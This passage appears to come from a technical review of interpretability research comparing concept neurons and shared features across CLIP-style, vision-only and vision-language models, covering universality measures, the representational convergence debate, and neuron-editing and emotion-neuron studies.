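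The finding weakens the case for a single dictionary like SPARC's, but it does not undermine Cornet and colleagues' results, because correlating responses does not require features to have the same direction. It also does not contradict the 2021 claim about multimodal neurons, because Lee and colleagues compared pictures with captions that went through the text encoder, whereas the Spider-Man neuron is in the image encoder and responds to pictures of words. SigLIP's star feature suggests that a picture of a word and a picture of the object it names can share a direction in the image encoder.

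An autoencoder's training also affects how well its features connect pictures and text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that generates text about images. They grouped neighbouring image patches that the model treated as related and encouraged each feature to cover a whole group. In one layer, the average overlap between features and coherent regions of the picture rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and in another, more features had consistent meanings across pictures and text. A study of one model is not evidence of recurrence, but it shows that two autoencoders can find different features in the same network. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if all the autoencoders have the same design and training, as they did in Cornet and colleagues' study.

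## Comparisons that vary the training data and the objective

Matching can show that two models share a feature, but not which part of their training produced it. For example, the Brazil feature that CLIP has and DINOv2 seems to lack could come from CLIP's captions or from its images. Separating these influences requires models that differ in only one respect. The CLIP variant that predicted captions word by word was an early case, but only one remark about its features has been published. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* has the largest set of controlled comparisons. It covers 162 image models, about 20 of them trained on captions.

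### Fifty dimensions for each model

The researchers showed every model the same 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection from which they took 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object. They recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer and computed how similar the model makes each pair of pictures:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation vector for picture $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated this large table with a much smaller one:

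$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge 0$$

$W$ has a row for each picture and a column for each of the model's 50 dimensions. Each entry, called a loading, measures how strongly a picture belongs to a dimension. If pictures of a dog and a cat both have a loading of 0.9 on an animal dimension and zero on the rest, the formula gives them a similarity of 0.81.

The ban on negative loadings rules out most rotations of the columns of $W$. Without the ban, rotating the columns would give the same similarities from a different set of dimensions, so comparing single dimensions between models would be pointless.

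Two models could, however, share all 50 dimensions without sharing a single neuron, because the similarities depend only on distances between activation vectors, and rotation leaves those distances unchanged. A shared dimension is therefore closest to the weakest form of recurrence, the decodable concept. The dimensions are also broad. If 50 of them divided the 1,854 kinds of object evenly, each would cover about 37.

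### Scoring how often a dimension reappears

The researchers compared dimensions from different models by taking the squared cosine between their columns of loadings. They paired the dimensions of the two models one to one, as Li and colleagues had done with units. If each dimension could instead take its best match, 43% of the dimensions in the other model would never be chosen, while others would be chosen repeatedly. The choice of rule made little difference to the ranking, though, and scores from the two rules correlated at 0.978.

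Because loadings cannot be negative, even unrelated columns have a cosine above zero. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the other model's pictures 1,000 times, repeated the pairing each time, and found the value $a$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

where $s$ is the original score, and any negative result becomes zero. A score of 0.5 with a chance level of 0.2 becomes 0.375. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models.

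The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When the researchers repeated the factorisation of the same model from different starting points, the median agreement between runs was 0.84. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling, which would probably have been lower if they had also retrained the model.

Random noise scored 0.030 on average, the raw pixels of the photographs 0.031 and untrained networks 0.047, compared with 0.196 for trained models. But untrained networks scored 0.223 on average against one another. The photographs and the design of the networks are evidently enough to produce considerable agreement without learning, though training leads models to agree on different dimensions from those that untrained networks share.

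### What the shared dimensions are about

Online raters looked at 64 of the highest-loading pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the pictures shared a concept, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither. The majority chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the majority saw a shared concept, with or without a shared visual property. A typical rater agreed with the majority only two times out of three, but noisy ratings are unlikely to explain such a large difference in how often the majority chose "neither".

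A check without raters gave a similar result. If a dimension is about a kind of object, all 12 pictures of that kind should have similar loadings on it. Dimensions with a larger share of their variation between kinds of object, rather than within them, tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.63.

Most of the 162 models never learned from captions, so broad concepts such as animals and food can evidently be learned without them. This is compatible with Cornet and colleagues' finding that some features appear only in caption-trained models, since those features tend to connect things that look different. Models also differ in much of what they represent, as the least universal dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the most universal ones.

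Studying the second-to-last layer, where networks prepare their output, might have favoured conceptual dimensions. The more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths, but raters judged only 3% of dimensions near the input purely conceptual.

One explanation for the agreement is that the visual world has structure that any good vision system picks up. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects (correlation 0.74), and at predicting which of three objects people consider the odd one out (0.76). Universality also rose in eight of nine models given extra training to match human judgements of similarity.

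### Changing one part of the training

The table shows the comparisons in which the researchers varied one factor and held the others roughly constant.

| What varied | Models | What stayed the same | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | Classification of ImageNet pictures | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
| Visual task | 23 | ResNet-50, Taskonomy pictures | Clear (p < 0.001) |
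| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Contrastive higher, not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Captions, pictures alone, or both | 9 | Vision transformers, YFCC15M pictures | Captions alone lowest, not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Smaller or larger ImageNet | 12 | Matched architectures | None detected (p > 0.99) |
| Web collection | 7 | ViT-L/14, CLIP's objective | Less spread than in random groups of models (p = 0.009) |
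| Subject of the pictures | 4 | AlexNet, objective | Faces 0.056, scenes 0.086, objects 0.102 and 0.106; no test reported |

The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That conclusion is fair for architecture, where the comparison was fairly large. But the training task did matter in Taskonomy, a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures for different tasks. The network trained to classify objects scored highest, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. The gap between them was 0.125, which is large given that the averages for different types of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. Training a network to sort pictures by meaning seems to produce more of the dimensions found in other models.

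The last row suggests that the training images also matter when their range of subjects is narrow enough. The network trained only on faces had the fewest shared dimensions, even though its dataset was more than twice the size of ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because the comparison includes only four networks and their datasets differ in size as well as subject.

### Seven CLIP models from seven web collections

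The comparison most relevant to recurrence covers seven models that share the ViT-L/14 architecture and CLIP's contrastive objective. One is OpenAI's original, and the others were trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp-XL, DFN-2B and two versions of MetaCLIP's collection. If OpenAI's choice of images had given its model an unusual set of concepts, the original might stand out from the other six.

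The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the seven models' universality and compared it with that of 10,000 random groups of seven drawn from all 162 models. Fewer than 1% of the random groups were as uniform. By this measure, changing the web collection has less effect on universality than the combined differences among all 162 models.

This comparison is lenient. The 25 Taskonomy networks have unusually low scores, and about 70% of random groups of seven would include at least one of them, which widens the typical spread of scores within a group. Seven large models trained on varied web pictures would probably look uniform by comparison, even if the choice of collection had a moderate effect. Drawing the random groups only from large, capable models would have made the test stricter.

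A more basic limitation is that universality measures how much a model shares with the whole set of 162, most of which were trained without captions. Two CLIP models could have similar scores without sharing anything with each other, for example if one shared its animal and food dimensions with other models and the second shared its vehicle and furniture dimensions. Agreement among the seven also barely affects the scores. If a dimension of OpenAI's model had a perfect match in each of the other six, these matches would add only 6/161, or about 0.04, to its universality.

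The same arithmetic applies to any concept that only caption-trained models have. The set includes 19 such models, according to its list of training objectives. If all 19 shared a dimension perfectly and no other model had it, that dimension would score 18/161, or about 0.11. This is well below the average for trained models, so a concept that recurs in every CLIP-style model would count as fairly specific to one model.

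The direct test would match dimensions between every pair of the seven models, which makes 21 comparisons. It would need no new training, because the researchers have published every model's dimensions online. It still could not reveal a neuron for a celebrity or a brand, because THINGS consists of photographs of everyday objects, and 50 dimensions are too few for anything so specific.

### The same pictures with and without captions

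The SLIP family of models separates the effect of captions from that of the pictures. It consists of vision transformers trained in three ways on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned pictures. One group learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does. A second was trained without the captions, using SimCLR, a method in which a model learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. The third group was trained on both tasks.

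The models trained on captions alone had the lowest universality, but the difference was not significant. With only nine models, three for each kind of training, this result is weak evidence that captions have no effect. The researchers multiplied their p-values to correct for multiple comparisons. Their test statistic, $F(2,6)=3.80$, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09 before this correction. They estimate that the objective accounts for 38% of the variation among the nine models, which would be a large effect if it held in a larger sample.

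The caption-trained models could score low on universality because captions lead them to form concepts that visual-only models lack, and such concepts would have few counterparts among the 162 models. The result still makes it less likely that captions are responsible for the broad object categories that most models share.

YFCC15M is also much smaller than CLIP's training set of 400 million pairs. Rare concepts such as individual people may need more examples than it contains. Still, the design would suit a study of concept neurons well. Researchers could show the nine models photographs, drawings and written names of famous people and places, and count the dedicated units that each kind of training produces.

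### Coupled units without paired captions

Every CLIP-style model learns from pairs, so a comparison within that family cannot show whether a model needs to know which text belongs to which picture. *Better Together* tests this with a network that processes two kinds of input, such as pictures and text, in alternating batches. Each kind has its own small encoder and decoder, but everything passes through the same shared layers in between. In the version that uses no labels, the loss is

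$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(g_X(h(f_X(x))),x\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\ell\big(g_Y(h(f_Y(y))),y\big)$$

where $x$ is a visual input, $y$ is a text, $f$ and $g$ are the encoders and decoders, and $h$ is the shared network. The first term asks the network to reconstruct or continue the visual input, and the second does the same for the text. No term contains both $x$ and $y$, so the loss does not reward the network for matching them.

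The researchers looked for coupled units using MUStARD, a set of 690 video clips from television shows, each with a transcript and a label for sarcasm. For each unit in the network, they measured the correlation across clips between its activation for the video and its activation for the words. The baseline was the highest correlation of any unit in an untrained network. Several units in the trained network had much higher correlations, which grew during training. The best units' correlations reached about 0.6 to 0.8 for clips without sarcasm but were lower for sarcastic clips, perhaps because a sarcastic speaker's expression and words don't match.

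Chance is an unlikely cause. With 690 clips, the correlation between unrelated activations would typically be about 0.04, and a search through a few hundred units would rarely find one above 0.15. A simpler link between remarks and clips is harder to exclude. Longer remarks tend to come with longer clips, so a unit that tracks length would correlate strongly, as would a unit that distinguishes one show from another. The untrained baseline accounts only for the part of these effects that exists before training. Comparing clips of similar length from the same show would be a better control.

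The researchers also do not report which clips activate the coupled units most, so nobody knows whether any of them represents a person, an emotion or something with no clear name. These units receive text as a separate input, not as writing in a picture. The experiment makes it plausible that shared weights and related subject matter are enough to couple some units without paired data, but it does not show that this produces concept neurons like CLIP's.

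A classification experiment in the same study supports the idea that the text and pictures must have related subject matter. With one labelled picture per category, a scene classifier was 34.2% accurate. Adding unpaired text about the same scenes raised this to 41.8%, while text about car models raised it only to 35.3%. With more pictures per category, the text about cars brought no improvement. However, the category labels linked texts and pictures on the same subject, so the network did not learn from entirely unlinked data.

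### Whether models are converging

These comparisons are part of a wider dispute about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution.

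Their measure uses nearest neighbours. For each picture $i$, it finds the $k$ most similar pictures according to model A and according to model B, and computes the overlap:

$$\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues measured how much models agree on each picture's neighbours, averaged over all pictures, with a score of 1 meaning they always agree. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, and CLIP agreed with language models more than vision-only models did.

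*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found no such relationship with ability. Across 101 models, universality had a rank correlation of −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Huh and colleagues measured ability on many tasks and compared strong models with other strong models, whereas the later study used one task and compared every model with all the others.

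Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence for convergence between vision and language models. In addition to the problem of searching many layers, they found that wide models look more alike than they are. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between two models' tables of similarities:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert\bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar K_B\rVert}$$

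$\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$ are the tables after centring. The score for two unrelated models is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the width of the layers and $n$ is the number of pictures. Large models are usually wider, so their scores rise with size even if they have nothing in common. The chance level for nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

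They tested 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They named this pattern, convergence on neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

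Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the ten nearest of 1,024 pictures make up about 1% of the set, and that the picture nearest to one of a car may be the only other car in the set. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large set, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same position, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. The overlap remained stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the set.

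In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of both criticisms. They argue that the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. Stretching all the distances in a model unevenly, without changing their order, lowers CKA but leaves every point's neighbours the same. They also attribute the falling overlap in larger sets at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed, because the same number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger set.

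Shi and colleagues object to the correction that Gröger and colleagues use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has a score of 0.30 and a chance level of 0.10, and a large one has 0.34 and 0.20. The correction, which has the same form as the one for dimensions above, gives 0.22 for the small model and 0.18 for the large one, so the large model now scores lower. This is right if the chance level applies to the layers that produced the score. But when a study reports the best of many pairs of layers, the chance level can come from other layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend. They therefore regard convergence of the overall arrangement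 as an open question.

Shi and colleagues also studied the effect of the objective in a simplified mathematical model of contrastive learning. Given enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives produced the same ordering of distances but different distances. If this carried over to real networks, CLIP and SigLIP would have the same pictures as neighbours but arrange them differently overall. But several of the model's predictions failed in the group's tests on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so this is at most a hypothesis about CLIP and SigLIP.

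### What convergence would mean for concept neurons

Like the 50 dimensions, these measures depend only on similarities or distances, so none of them can detect a shared neuron. Two models could converge completely in the Platonic sense without a single matched unit. They could also both have a Spider-Man neuron and differ in almost every other respect, because one neuron among 2,560 has little influence on most distances. Huh and colleagues cite the Rosetta neurons of 2023 as evidence of convergence in individual neurons, but they do not examine neurons in their own experiments.

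The dispute matters more for whether a concept is decodable. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, a sufficiently capable model should represent Spider-Man in much the same way as CLIP does, whatever its training objective. Larger visual-only models might then develop the clear Brazil feature that DINOv2 lacks. Huh and colleagues allow for an exception when two kinds of input carry different information. Names could be such a case, because the letters look nothing like the person, and a visual-only model could connect a written name to a person only through pictures that contain both.

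The Aristotelian hypothesis makes the narrower prediction that a photograph of Spider-Man should have largely the same pictures as its nearest neighbours in two CLIP-style models. Researchers could test this directly. If the neighbours in both models include drawings of him and pictures of his written name, then both models connect his photographs, drawings and name, though perhaps through many neurons rather than one. As with matching neurons, the test set would need many pictures of him and of similar characters.

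Koepke and colleagues describe coarse agreement between vision models and language models, which would be enough for broad concepts such as food but probably not for individual people. Agreement between models that take the same kind of input persisted in the larger sets, so the drop in agreement between vision and language models is little reason to doubt that two image encoders could share a fine-grained concept.

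## Concept neurons in models that generate text about images

CLIP can score how well a sentence fits a picture, but it cannot generate text. Models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, such as LLaVA, join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder produces a vector for each patch of the picture. A connector, often a single learned matrix, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

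A concept neuron could be in the image encoder or the language model. One in the image encoder would be the same kind of unit as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. Most researchers have looked in the language model, where they call a neuron multimodal if pictures of something activate it and it makes the model more likely to write words for that thing. Unlike the 2021 test, this definition links the neuron to language through the words the model writes, so the neuron need not respond to a picture of a written word.

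### Units in a language model trained only on text

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that connects BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained without images. Both stayed frozen, and only the connector, a matrix of about four million weights, was trained on captioned images.

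The researchers scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the first noun of the caption:

$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the value of neuron $k$ at one image patch, before the nonlinear function, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun $c$. If a neuron has the value 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the score for "horse", then $g$ is 0.6, which is roughly how far the score would fall if someone set the neuron to zero.

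To find the words a neuron promotes, Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied its output weights by the matrix that GPT-J uses to turn its last vector into word scores. One neuron in layer 14 promotes words like "horses" and "ponies". Another, in layer 12, promotes "swimming" and "fishes", and they found it most active on parts of pictures that show water.

Across 1,000 photographs, words from high-scoring neurons fitted the picture better than words from other pictures' neurons, scoring 23.4 against 21.7 on a CLIP-based measure. The model's own captions scored 23.6. The comparison excluded about half of the high-scoring neurons because they mostly promoted word fragments or punctuation. The ranking is also imprecise for individual neurons. For one photograph, the top five neurons promote words for kittens, caged birds, aircraft, boats and mosquitoes, all at the same patch.

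Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of those in GPT-J's MLPs, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers made little difference. The high-scoring neurons together evidently carry the picture's content into the caption, but because thousands were switched off at once, the experiment cannot show that the model depends on a single horse neuron.

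Neither BEIT nor GPT-J came from CLIP, so the horse neuron is not a copy of anything in CLIP. GPT-J's weights never changed, so the neuron also existed before GPT-J received any pictures. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that such neurons do not require joint training on pictures and text. That is right about the neurons, although the connector needed captions to learn how to activate them. The words nearest to the connector's output vectors fitted the picture no better than the words nearest to random vectors. The translation from picture to word therefore happens inside GPT-J, where most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

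### Neurons that promote the next word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, examined two widely used models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They measured each neuron at the moment when the model is about to write a noun $t$:

$$s_{i,t}=o_i\,(w_i\cdot u_t)$$

where $o_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ holds its output weights and $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the word. This counts only the neuron's direct effect on the word, and ignores any effect through later layers. That probably explains why these neurons were mostly in the higher layers, whereas the ones in GPT-J were in earlier layers.

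For a photograph of a church in the snow, the three LLaVA neurons that Pan and colleagues' score ranks highest promote "church", "religious" and words including "Luther" and "Bishop", respectively. The gradient score from the GPT-J study picked neurons for "bird", "backwards" and assorted fragments. Pan and colleagues found the same advantage for their score across 1,000 pictures, but the comparison favours it because it selects neurons partly for promoting the noun, and the test then measures how closely their words resemble that noun.

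Their test of specificity has a similar problem. LLaVA's top neurons scored an average of 2.33 for ten related words and 0.01 for ten random ones. But the related words were the ones each neuron promotes most, so they would score higher almost by definition.

The researchers also measured how often neurons recur across pictures within a single model. For a given noun, they took five pictures containing it, listed the top 100 neurons for each, and counted the neurons on all five lists. There were more than 20 in LLaVA and mostly more than 40 in InstructBLIP. These figures are not evidence that the two models have the same neurons. The formula also makes some overlap between pictures likely, because $w_i\cdot u_t$ is the same for every picture. A neuron with a strong connection to "church" will tend to rank highly whenever the model is about to write "church".

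The church photograph hints at a counterpart, because LLaVA's top neuron and InstructBLIP's promote the same five words for it: "church", "Church", "churches", "Kirche" and "Kirchen". Both language models belong to Meta's LLaMA family and divide text into the same tokens, and a neuron that promotes a word in both English and German probably comes from training on text. Running the two language models on sentences about churches, without pictures, would show whether these neurons depend on the image encoder.

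Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun to test their influence. LLaVA had described one picture as a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. With noise in the "sky" neurons, its caption was still fluent but no longer mentioned the sky. The top neurons clearly matter, since noise in five random neurons changed nothing. But noise in the "tree" neurons produced gibberish, so the damage was not always limited to the neurons' own word.

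A more controlled edit replaced one word with another. The researchers changed a neuron's output weights from $w$ to $w'$ by minimising

$$o_i\,(w'\cdot u_0-w'\cdot u_1)+\beta\lVert w'-w\rVert$$

where $u_0$ belongs to the old word and $u_1$ to the new one. The first term makes the neuron favour the new word, and the second keeps the change small. After an edit based on one picture of a bird, LLaVA also called the bird in a second picture a cat or a horse, depending on the edit, and described a river scene without birds as before. The edit shows that these neurons affect which word the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what they detect, because it changes the neurons' output and leaves their response to the picture alone.

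### Features that respond to both text and pictures

In an early large-scale study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature is a dedicated unit for one place, but like other autoencoder features, it may not correspond to a neuron.

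There is similar tentative evidence from smaller public models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active for pictures of an ImageNet category with the 1% most active for text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of the categories examined, though the study treats this result as preliminary.

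Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tried to count such features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used an autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 24 and examined the first 5,000. For each feature, a larger model proposed one label based on the five pictures that activated the feature most and another based on the five texts that did. They counted a feature as multimodal if the similarity between its two labels was above 0.8 under both the text encoder of CLIP and that of ALIGN, a similar model from Google.

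By this rule, 132 features were multimodal, 470 visual and 2,291 textual. The multimodal ones include features for breakfast food and for paddling a kayak or surfboard. The number of multimodal features depends heavily on the threshold, with 223 at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. Among the first 1,000 features, it also fell from 19 to 9 when the researchers switched to another image dataset.

The visual and textual labels are not independent of each other either. To improve them, Lanza and colleagues gave the labelling model each picture with its question and answer, and each text with its picture. Either label could therefore describe content from the other modality, which would make some features look more multimodal than they are. Labelling the pictures without text, and the texts without pictures, would avoid this.

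### Emotion neurons in three models, and emotion directions in four

Emotion neurons have more evidence in these models than any other family from 2021. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* looked for them in the language models of three systems that accept text, pictures and sound. For each neuron and emotion, Zhao and colleagues measured how often the neuron was active while the model correctly recognised that emotion in a face. They ranked neurons by the gap between their highest and second-highest frequencies, and selected the top 0.5% for each emotion. They then tested these neurons on new faces.

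The table shows the change in recognition accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral expressions.

| Model | Neurons off: their own emotion | Neurons off: other emotions | Neurons amplified: their own emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 | +2.5 | +16.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | +0.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −10.4 | +0.3 | +3.0 |

Random sets of neurons of the same size changed accuracy by about one point at most. Neurons selected from recordings of speech also affected the recognition of faces, with accuracy for the matching emotion falling by 18.1, 5.3 and 7.2 points. The models answered with a letter, and the order of the options varied, so the neurons do not simply promote a particular letter.

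This is good evidence that each model has groups of neurons specialised for emotions. But in models of this size, 0.5% of the neurons is thousands per emotion, so the test does not isolate anything like CLIP's single happiness neuron. The researchers measured the overlap between neurons for faces and neurons for speech within each model, but did not match neurons between the three models.

More closely matched pictures could help isolate the emotion itself. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs expressive pictures with versions that an image editor has made neutral, so most other details stay the same.

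In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B with one another, using directions instead of neurons. For each of six emotions, they averaged a model's activations over many examples, subtracted the average over all six emotions, and removed directions along which neutral examples also varied.

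The direction for an emotion in Ministral had a cosine near zero with the one in Qwen3-VL, as expected for two separate activation spaces. The researchers therefore showed both models the same pictures and found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best aligned their activations:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the two models' activations for one picture. With 3,000 ImageNet pictures, which the researchers had not chosen for emotion, the average cosine for matching emotions rose to 0.47. With neutral faces it reached 0.70.

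Adding Ministral's aligned direction for an emotion to Qwen3-VL's activations raised the log-probability of that emotion by 3.3 with the ImageNet alignment and 4.1 with the neutral-face alignment, compared with 5.0 for Qwen3-VL's own direction. Without alignment, Ministral's direction had essentially no selective effect. Directions averaged over the three models also worked in two sizes of Gemma-3, neither of which was used to compute them.

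Two of the three original models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, both use the language model Qwen3-8B, according to *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026), so they are not fully independent. The comparisons with Ministral and Gemma-3 are therefore more informative than the one between those two.

Even there, the result is closer to a shared decodable concept than to a matched neuron, because a rotation can align two models that have no neurons in common. The researchers could test for matched neurons by pairing MLP neurons one-to-one instead of using a rotation, then measuring how much of the agreement remains. None of the studies in this section pairs individual neurons from two separately built models by their responses to the same images.

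### Which parts the models share

A unit that two models inherited from the same component counts as one discovery, as with copies of CLIP's encoder. The shared component can be the vision encoder or the language model. *SAVERA* (2026) cites Pach and colleagues for evidence that changing sparse features in the vision encoder can alter the text that the combined model writes. Such a feature may influence LLaVA's answers even though it came from CLIP.

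Inheritance from the language model is harder to notice. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found a large overlap between the neurons that reasoning problems activate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model from the same family. Some overlap remained between models built on different language models. Related models can keep neurons in the same positions as in a common ancestor, but neuron numbering is arbitrary across unrelated models, so any overlap between them needs to be compared with the overlap between random sets of neurons. The study covers neurons for reasoning, not for people or places.

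Images activate inherited features better in some language models than in others. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) passed image vectors through an autoencoder trained on text and checked whether the descriptions of the active features fitted the image. With Gemma, the fit improved in later layers whether the encoder was CLIP or one of two vision-only models, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. With LLaMA, the fit stayed low throughout. A language model may therefore have a concept feature that responds little to images.

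Training on pictures can also change features the language model already had. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took autoencoders made for three text-only language models and trained them further on the versions of those models that accept pictures. They counted a feature as altered if it responded during picture questions and its direction was among the 25% that changed most. This selected about 5%, 20% and 13% of the features in the three models. The rule could select at most 25%, so these figures do not measure how much training changed the models overall.

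Removing features is more informative. In PaliGemma 2, removing each of ten features for spatial relations lowered accuracy on related questions by about 12 points on average, but by only 3 points in a version saved before the last stage of training. Removing the features for "behind" and "facing" lowered accuracy only in the later version. Both versions had already been trained on images, so comparing them does not fully separate the effect of that training from what the original language model already contained.

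The table lists the parts of the main models.

| Model | Image encoder | Language model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMBeR-BEIT | BEIT | GPT-J | Schwettmann and colleagues |
| LLaVA | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Pan and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | EVA ViT-g/14 | Vicuna-7B | Pan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | Llama 3 8B | Lanza and colleagues |
| LLaVA-MORE | CLIP ViT-L/14 in the standard version | Llama 3.1 8B | Batra and colleagues |
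| PaliGemma 2 | SigLIP | Gemma 2 2B | Batra and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SigLIP 2, trained further | Qwen3-8B | Xing and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternViT | Qwen3-8B | Xing and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mistral's own | Ministral 3 | Xing and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | Anthropic's own | Anthropic |

InstructBLIP is less independent of CLIP than it appears in the table, because EVA learned by predicting CLIP's features for hidden parts of pictures. Vicuna is a further-trained version of LLaMA.

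LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2 are a better pair to compare, since their image encoders and language models come from different laboratories. Batra and colleagues found features for "left of" and "right side of" in both models, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by roughly 10 to 31 points. This is reasonable evidence that separately built models of this kind can develop dedicated units for the same concept. However, both language models could have learned features for these spatial relations from text, and nobody correlated the two models' features over the same pictures.

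### People, places and brands

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is these models' clearest example of a feature for a place. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes features for countries and famous people, but mainly with text examples, so it provides weaker evidence that photographs of one person activate a dedicated feature. Anthropic has not released the model for others to test.

There is little sign of brand neurons. One neuron in GPT-J promotes "Chevrolet", but its other top words include "cars", "automotive" and "vehicle", so it is probably a neuron for cars. Pan and colleagues made LLaVA describe a white cat as "a white iPhone lying on a tree stump", but they did so by editing neurons for "cat", with "iPhone" as the replacement word, so the result is not evidence of an iPhone neuron.

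The methods make neurons for people and brands easy to miss. The GPT-J study kept a neuron only if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English dictionary words, which could exclude neurons that mostly promote surnames or company names. Pan and colleagues used only the first token of each noun, which for an uncommon name may be a meaningless fragment. Schwettmann and colleagues worked mainly with photographs of everyday scenes, whose captions would rarely mention a celebrity or a prominent logo first.
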